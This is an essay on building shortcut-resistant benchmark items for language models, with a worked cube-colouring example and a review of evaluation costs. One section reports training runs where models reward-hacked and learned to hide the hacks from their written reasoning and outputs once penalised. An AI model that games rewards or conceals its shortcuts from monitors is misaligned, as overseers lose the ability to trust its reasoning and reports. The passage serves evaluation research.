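A model can also write its proof in a formal language, so that a program can check whether every step follows from the rules. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) uses this method in ProofGrid, a set of 15 tasks in which models write, check or repair proofs in formal logic. The language is simple enough to explain in a short prompt. The checker accepts small departures from the required notation and finds the first real error, so a model can misplace a symbol and still get the mark.

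They chose tasks that need no specialist knowledge and that standard programs can't readily solve. For example, they left out problems that only require deciding whether a logical formula can be true, because a model could hand these to existing software. Proof scores also revealed differences between models with similar answer scores. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems with short answers, GPT-4.1 scored 87.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 91%. On one of the proof-writing tasks, the same two models scored 35% and 94%, respectively.

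A reliable checker will not accept a guess in place of a missing step, however convincing the guess looks. But it can certify only the formal statement it is given, which may not match the original problem. If someone formalised the mock AIME problem about a quadrilateral that cannot exist, the checker would accept a proof that the shorter side is 487 and also a proof that it is 5, because anything follows from contradictory conditions. ProofGrid avoids translation mistakes by stating its problems in formal logic from the start, but this means it cannot test skills such as choosing the right approximation for a physics problem.

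A formal proof also does not show that the model used the target reasoning. In the item about six consecutive primes, a formal proof could verify that the six numbers are prime and multiply them together. If the author wanted a theoretical argument instead, the proof would be valid but would not contain that argument. Someone would have to read the proof to find out which method it used.

### How the model found the answer

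All these methods grade the derivation the model wrote, which may not reflect how it found the answer. That hardly matters to an evaluator who only wants to know whether the model can produce sound derivations, because a set of sound derivations is direct evidence that it can.

Contamination matters more if the evaluator wants to know whether the model could have found the answer without help. A solver who has seen that the answer to Problem 6 of the 2025 IMO is 2,112 still has to prove it, but will not spend time trying to prove a wrong answer such as 4,048. A valid proof on a contaminated item therefore shows that the model can prove a known result, but not that it could have found the result itself.

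Ren and colleagues treat the order of the steps as evidence, but a model that recalled a compound first could easily write the derivation before the answer. It is safer for a judge to check whether the solution rules out the rivals and whether the calculations are correct, because a model cannot supply missing work by rearranging the text. The panel's poor results in chemistry suggest that this takes more effort.

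### Why training a model against a judge is different

A judge may also stop working if developers use it to train models. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally applied a penalty meant for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning as well. These shortcuts were reward hacks, in which a model earns a high training score without doing the task as intended. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Language about hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

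If there were 100 hacks at the start, about 11 of them unmentioned, and the total rose by 26%, as the signs of hacking did, there would be 126 at the end, about 46 of them unmentioned. In a comparable run where the penalty did not cover the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which suggests that penalizing the reasoning caused the change. This was one small run, and Google did not use it for any released model.

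Penalising only the final output may not avoid the problem. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note on small training experiments, describes models that learned not to admit to a form of cheating in their output. They also stopped mentioning it in their reasoning, although the penalty applied only to the output.

During training, each of the judge's verdicts changes the model slightly. If the judge penalises the shortcuts it detects, the model can score better either by deriving the answer or by hiding the shortcut, and training reinforces whichever works. A test does not change the model, so grading its solutions once cannot teach it to hide shortcuts. The model may still tailor its solutions to the judge if the instructions describe how the judge works. Developers can also create the same pressure as training by repeatedly choosing the version of the model that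 scores best.

Ren and colleagues suspect that models take shortcuts because training rewards only correct final answers, and they propose also penalising shortcuts in the process. Google's experience shows the risk of this. A model trained this way might derive more of its answers, or it might learn to write shortcuts that look like derivations, and the judge used in training would struggle to tell the difference. An evaluator would need a separate judge, not used in training, and experts to redo the key calculations.

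## Criteria for a shortcut-resistant item, applied to one example

Grading derivations is slow and judges make mistakes, so an author should first remove as many shortcuts as possible from the item itself. The table lists ten features to check. Support is "experimental" if someone has measured the shortcut or a way to prevent it, and "customary" if experienced writers recommend the check but haven't tested it.

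| Feature to check | Shortcut it blocks | Test to run | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named crux | Reaching the answer without the target reasoning | Write down the crux and the methods that count, then see whether other people's solutions go through it | Customary; Ren and colleagues (2026) supply the definition |
| Answer format | Eliminating options or working backwards from them | Remove the options and compare accuracy | Experimental: Raman and colleagues (2025), Chandak and colleagues (2025) |
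| Cues | Picking the option that looks right | If the options stay, hide the stem and put the key in each position in turn | Experimental: Gibb (1964) on people, Ovcharov (2026) on models |
| Guess probability | Guessing a common or symmetrical value | Ask several models many times for an immediate answer | Mostly customary: Zhu and colleagues (2025); O'Brien and colleagues (2025) measured guessing on altered sums |
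| Tolerance | Earning credit for a careless or rough result | Work out what the tempting wrong methods give and check that the grader rejects it | Customary: Zhu and colleagues (2025) |
| Small cases | Extending a pattern | Compute the first few cases and see which simple formulas reach the key | Mostly customary: Luong and colleagues (2025) altered items this way but did not measure the effect separately |
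| Known formulas | Recalling a result instead of deriving it | Search for the item, its answer and the formula behind it | Experimental on how often models do this: Ren and colleagues (2026); customary on the remedy |
| Available tools | Searching by computer | Try to solve the item with a short program | Experimental: Wang and colleagues (2026) |
| Independent test-solving | Any shortcut or error that the author has missed | Ask people who have not seen the key how they got their answers | Customary: vEnhance (2020), Chen (2024) |
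| Re-testing on new models | Shortcuts that only stronger models find | Repeat the tests when a clearly stronger model appears | Experimental: Ovcharov (2026) |

Most of the experiments show that models use a shortcut but don't show that the check prevents it. Removing the answer options is the best-supported remedy because researchers have compared scores with and without them.

People who write tests for students apply similar checks. *Assessing student learning in quantum computing* (2026) describes a test whose developers kept an item only if it matched the test's objectives, had acceptable statistics, worked well in interviews with instructors and students, and drew wrong answers they could interpret. Advice on AI items seldom includes this last check, but interpretable wrong answers are just as useful there.

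### A draft with several shortcuts

Suppose an author drafts this item:

*How many ways are there to paint each face of a cube in one of three colours, if two cubes that match after a rotation count as one? (A) 24, (B) 57, (C) 243, (D) 729.*

The correct answer is 57. The main difficulty is correctly accounting for colourings that look the same after certain rotations, as an all-red cube does after any rotation.

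A solver can pick the key without doing so. There are 3⁶ = 729 colourings if rotations are ignored, which rules out D. A cube has 24 rotations, so at most 24 colourings can match one another, and the answer must be at least 729/24, or about 30.4. That rules out A. Many colourings belong to groups of 24, so the answer should be nearer to 30 than to 243, which leaves only B.

Even without the options, a model could answer the draft item from memory, because textbooks and websites give both the number 57 and the general formula for *k* colours, (*k*⁶ + 3*k*⁴ + 12*k*³ + 8*k*²)/24.

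### The revised item

The author removes the options, raises the number of colours and adds a condition:

*You paint each face of a cube in one of seven colours, giving opposite faces different colours. Two colourings count as the same if a rotation turns one into the other. Mirror images count as different unless a rotation also matches them. How many different colourings are there?*

The published formula gives a wrong answer, 5,390, because of the condition on opposite faces. *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (2026) recommends adding non-standard constraints like this one so that looking up the original problem doesn't help.

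The author still has to check that nobody has published the altered version. Under the checklist in *Teaching AI Through Benchmark Construction* (2026), writers try combinations of the item's terms in several search engines and make sure that a solver cannot bypass the intermediate steps by searching. For a counting item, searching for the sequence of answers to small cases is also worthwhile. Here the answers for two to six colours are 1, 11, 76, 340 and 1,135, and a solver who finds this sequence in an online collection may find the next number beside it.

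The item uses seven colours so that the wrong method still gives a whole number. Each of the three pairs of opposite faces can be coloured in 7 × 6 = 42 ways, so there are 42³ = 74,088 colourings before allowing for rotations. A solver who skips the crux will divide this by 24 and get 3,087, with no warning that the answer is wrong. With five or eight colours, the same division would leave a fraction and reveal the mistake. Three or four colours would also give a whole number, but the correct answers, 11 and 76, are small enough to find by listing cases.

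### Counting rotation by rotation

A standard theorem, Burnside's lemma, gives the correct answer as an average. For each of the 24 rotations, the solver counts the permitted colourings that look the same afterwards, then adds the counts and divides by 24. This works because each colouring in a group of *m* matching colourings looks the same after 24/*m* of the rotations, so every group contributes *m* × 24/*m* = 24 to the total.

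| Rotation | How many | Colourings each leaves unchanged | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| No turn at all | 1 | 74,088 | Every permitted colouring stays the same |
| Quarter turn about an axis through two opposite faces | 6 | 0 | All four side faces would have to match, including opposite ones |
| Half turn about the same kind of axis | 3 | 0 | It swaps opposite side faces |
| Half turn about an axis through the midpoints of two opposite edges | 6 | 0 | It swaps one pair of opposite faces |
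| Third of a turn about an axis through two opposite corners | 8 | 42 | The three faces at one corner share a colour, and the other three share a different one |

The total is 74,088 + 8 × 42 = 74,424, and dividing by 24 gives 3,101.

A solver can also count the groups without the lemma. The only permitted colourings that any turn leaves unchanged have one colour on the three faces around a corner and a second colour on the other three. There are 21 ways to choose the two colours. Each choice gives eight colourings, one for each corner, and these form a single group because each can be turned into any of the others. That makes 21 groups containing 168 colourings. The remaining 73,920 colourings fall into 3,080 groups of 24, which brings the total to 3,101 groups.

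The author should therefore state the crux as something like "allow for colourings that some turns leave unchanged". "Apply Burnside's lemma" would be too narrow because it excludes a valid method.

### What the wrong answers reveal

Each likely mistake in the revised item leads to a different number.

| Answer | Likely mistake |
|---|---|
| 74,088 | The solver ignored rotations |
| 3,087 | The solver divided by 24 without the crux |
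| 5,390 | The solver used the published formula and ignored the condition on opposite faces |
| 1,771 | The solver treated mirror images as the same |

If many models answer 1,771, the author should suspect the wording before blaming the models. If many answer 3,087, the item is working as intended, provided the grader marks that answer wrong. 3,087 is only 14 below the key, a difference of less than 0.5%. Ren and colleagues accepted final answers within 5% of the reference. Under that rule, anything from 2,946 to 3,256 would count as correct, including the 3,087 from a solver who skipped the crux. A count has an exact value, so the author can require it.

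Adding colours makes the answer harder to find by listing cases, but it also brings the careless answer closer to the correct one. With four colours, the careless answer would be 72 and the correct one 76, a difference of more than 5%.

The size of the answer is also a poor measure of how easy it is to guess. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) contains instructions for an AI reviewer to rate how guessable a task is from 0 to 3. A task gets 1 if guessing would seldom succeed, for example less than 10% of the time, and 2 if it would succeed more often. It gets 3 if there is also clear evidence that the model is guessing the answer. The instructions give decimal answers as an example of a 0, on the grounds that they are almost impossible to guess.

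That is too generous, because a solver who guesses at the key step can still calculate all the digits. The 10% threshold is also too loose for a hard benchmark, where a model's total score may be little higher than that.

The cube item is an illustration and not a serious test of current models, since Burnside's lemma is undergraduate material. An author could use the same checks on a harder item.

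### What a program can still do

A model that can run code can solve this item without the crux. A short program can go through all 7⁶ = 117,649 colourings, discard those with matching opposite faces, group the rest by applying the 24 rotations, and count the groups. This takes fewer than two million rotations, which run in seconds. Like the search for six consecutive primes, this search establishes the answer but gives the evaluator no evidence that the model can reason about rotations.

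Raising the number of colours does not solve the problem. With 1,000 colours there are 10¹⁸ colourings, too many to check one by one, but the solver can work up from small cases. No colouring uses more than six colours, so the answer is a sum of six terms, one for each number of colours used. Each term is the number of patterns that use exactly that many colours, multiplied by the number of ways to choose those colours. This sum is a polynomial in *k* of degree 6, so seven values determine it. A program can quickly compute the values for zero to six colours (0, 0, 1, 11, 76, 340 and 1,135). Fitting a polynomial to them gives 3,101 for seven colours and the right answer for 1,000.

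Asking for a formula instead of a number would not help either, because the fit produces the formula. A solver who assumes that the degree is 6 is guessing, but one who explains why it cannot be higher has a complete proof without ever considering which colourings each rotation leaves unchanged.

This leaves the author with two remedies, banning code or grading the derivation. Without code, fitting the polynomial would mean finding up to 1,135 different colourings by hand, whereas the argument about rotations takes a few lines. But a score obtained without code is weak evidence of what a model can do with code.

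*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 100 research-level questions by 49 mathematicians. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68 without a code interpreter and 90 with one. The run with code also used a higher reasoning setting, which may explain part of the gain, and the run without code often used up its token limit on repeated web searches. Earlier models had done worse with code than without it, because they tried brute-force computations that timed out. An author who tests an item only on models that use code badly may wrongly conclude that the item resists search.

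If the evaluator grades the derivation instead, they have to specify which methods earn credit in both the marking scheme and the stem. If the stem doesn't ask for a rotation argument, a model that runs a conclusive search has answered the question, and marking it down for omitting that argument would be unfair.

### What guess-resistance costs

Answers that are laborious to calculate can turn a test of ideas into a test of arithmetic. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* argues that this has happened to the AIME, where the main idea is usually obvious to anyone who has seen enough similar problems and the difficulty lies in calculating correctly in the time allowed. The medallist who wrote it also helped choose problems for contests with numerical answers and found creative ones surprisingly hard to write. The cube item needs little arithmetic, and the item's writer could remove most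 of it by accepting (42³ + 8 × 42)/24 as a final answer, which a grading program can evaluate. This would not help with items whose answers take pages of algebra to write down even as unevaluated expressions.

Guess-resistance also excludes good questions with simple answers. The most direct question about the crux of the cube item is which kinds of turn leave some permitted colouring unchanged. Only one kind does, a third of a turn about a corner-to-corner axis. The answer could be any combination of the four kinds of turn, so there are 16 possible answers. A random guess would be right about 6% of the time, and an informed guess would be right more often. The revised item has a large number as its answer partly to avoid this, but finding that number takes extra steps that the author does not care about.

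Mathematicians at the Leipzig workshop had the same difficulty. Stump and colleagues asked for questions whose answers a reader could not realistically guess in several tries without doing any working, and they did not accept proofs as answers. They report that some questions still had only a few possible answers, which made them easy to guess.

Requiring answers that a program can check has a similar effect on research problems. FrontierMath: Open Problems is a benchmark of unsolved problems, each with its own checking program, or verifier. Epoch AI acknowledges in the FAQ of *About FrontierMath* that this gives the problems "a constructive bent". Each answer is a specific object or algorithm that is hard to find but practical to check, such as a whole-number solution to an equation. Many important questions do not fit this form, and the selection leans towards combinatorics and number theory.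 Epoch AI adds that AI may turn out to be especially good at problems that do fit.

A verifier can usually confirm that a proposed object has the required properties, but not that no such object exists. One of the problems, for example, amounts to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, a famous open question about the shapes of four-dimensional spaces. If the conjecture is true, no answer can pass. Epoch AI estimates, from rough guesses about each problem, that between 10% and 40% of the benchmark has no solution that a verifier could accept. The mathematician Dan Romik, a member of the benchmark's editorial board, notes in the board's commentary for Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* that the design favours finding counterexamples over showing that every object of some kind has a property. A high score would therefore be strong evidence that a model can find constructions,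 but weak evidence that it can prove general statements.

Formal proofs can cover more of mathematics. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) selected 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and required a proof or disproof that the proof checker Lean accepts. False conjectures cause no difficulty, since a model can prove the negation. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four systems scored 0%. These scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, particularly if the argument relies on standard results that Lean's library lacks. Epoch AI avoided Lean partly for this reason. Thomas Bloom worked on both projects and regards them as complementary.

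Requiring a Lean proof would not make the cube item shortcut-resistant, though, because a formal proof that the answer is 3,101 could work through the colourings one by one.

### The cost in expert time

Each CritPt challenge took more than 40 hours of expert work, according to Zhu and colleagues, or over 2,800 hours for all 71. Coordinators and authors usually revised a draft at least three times, and up to ten times in the most complex cases. But when Sous had specialists re-examine 56 of the challenges, they found errors in 21. The official solutions were private, so the specialists had to solve each challenge themselves, which added a lot more work. Epoch AI also addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems, correcting 135 and removing 12.

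AI review can reduce this work. At Leipzig, it flagged 16 possible faults, which led the authors to revise 12 questions and withdraw three. After later model runs, the authors corrected four more answers, three of them to match GPT-5.5 Pro's. Having to write out a full solution also exposed several mistakes. This check takes little effort, and any author can do it before asking someone else to spend hours on the item.

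Grading derivations shifts work from writing items to marking answers. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the second round of First Proof needed 30 referees for 39 submissions. With two or three referees for each submission, that is between 78 and 117 reviews, and the organisers need more whenever they test a new system. A numerical key takes a great deal of effort to prepare but almost none to reuse. An evaluator who plans to test dozens of models on hundreds of items will usually need one, while an evaluator with ten items and three models can read the proofs.

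Re-testing takes comparatively little effort, and results change fast enough to justify it. When the Leipzig organisers first ran ten models once on each of the 100 questions, 41 questions went unsolved. After three further rounds, ending in September 2026, only one remained unsolved. The improvement came partly from newer models and partly from later rounds allowing more attempts or better tools. Weaker models that had 20 attempts each had already solved two of the four questions that every model failed in September. A fair re-test therefore needs repeated attempts as well as new models. Stump and colleagues also warn that the questions have been public since June and that papers containing related results will reach future training data, so some later gains will not reflect better mathematics.

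### Which criteria to drop

Few evaluations need all ten criteria. If experts will grade the derivation, the author can ignore guess probability, tolerance and small cases, because a correct number without an argument gets no credit. The cube item could then use two colours, for which the answer is 1. Each pair of opposite faces has one face of each colour, so the three faces of the first colour always meet at a corner, and a rotation can take any corner to any other. Proving this is still a fair test of geometric reasoning, even though the answer is trivial to guess.

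An evaluator who wants to know whether a model returns correct results in practical work can drop the named crux and the checks on small cases, known formulas and tools. An engineer who needs the number 3,101 will accept a program that counts the colourings. The author should still set a tolerance, based on how accurate the result has to be in use.

The checks on known formulas make no sense for a test of knowledge, because such a test is meant to measure recall. The original three-colour question, without its options, would be a reasonable test of whether a model knows a well-known result. If the options stay, the author still has to check for cues.

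Nobody can name the crux of an unsolved problem with confidence, so a benchmark of discovery cannot use that criterion. It can also allow every tool that researchers use, as Epoch AI does by giving models Python, a command line and web search. The checking program then needs much more scrutiny. Daniel Litt, another member of the editorial board, expects that some checking programs may test something weaker than the problem requires, or have a flaw that a model can exploit. He concludes that people will still have to review the solutions.

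An evaluator who only wants to rank models can often keep the answer options, but should still check for cues and compare the ranking with free-answer results on at least a sample of the items.

Independent test-solving is worth keeping for every purpose, because a wrong answer key or an ambiguous question spoils a test of recall as much as a test of proof. Re-testing is unnecessary if the evaluator will use the item once, report the date and models, and then publish the item.
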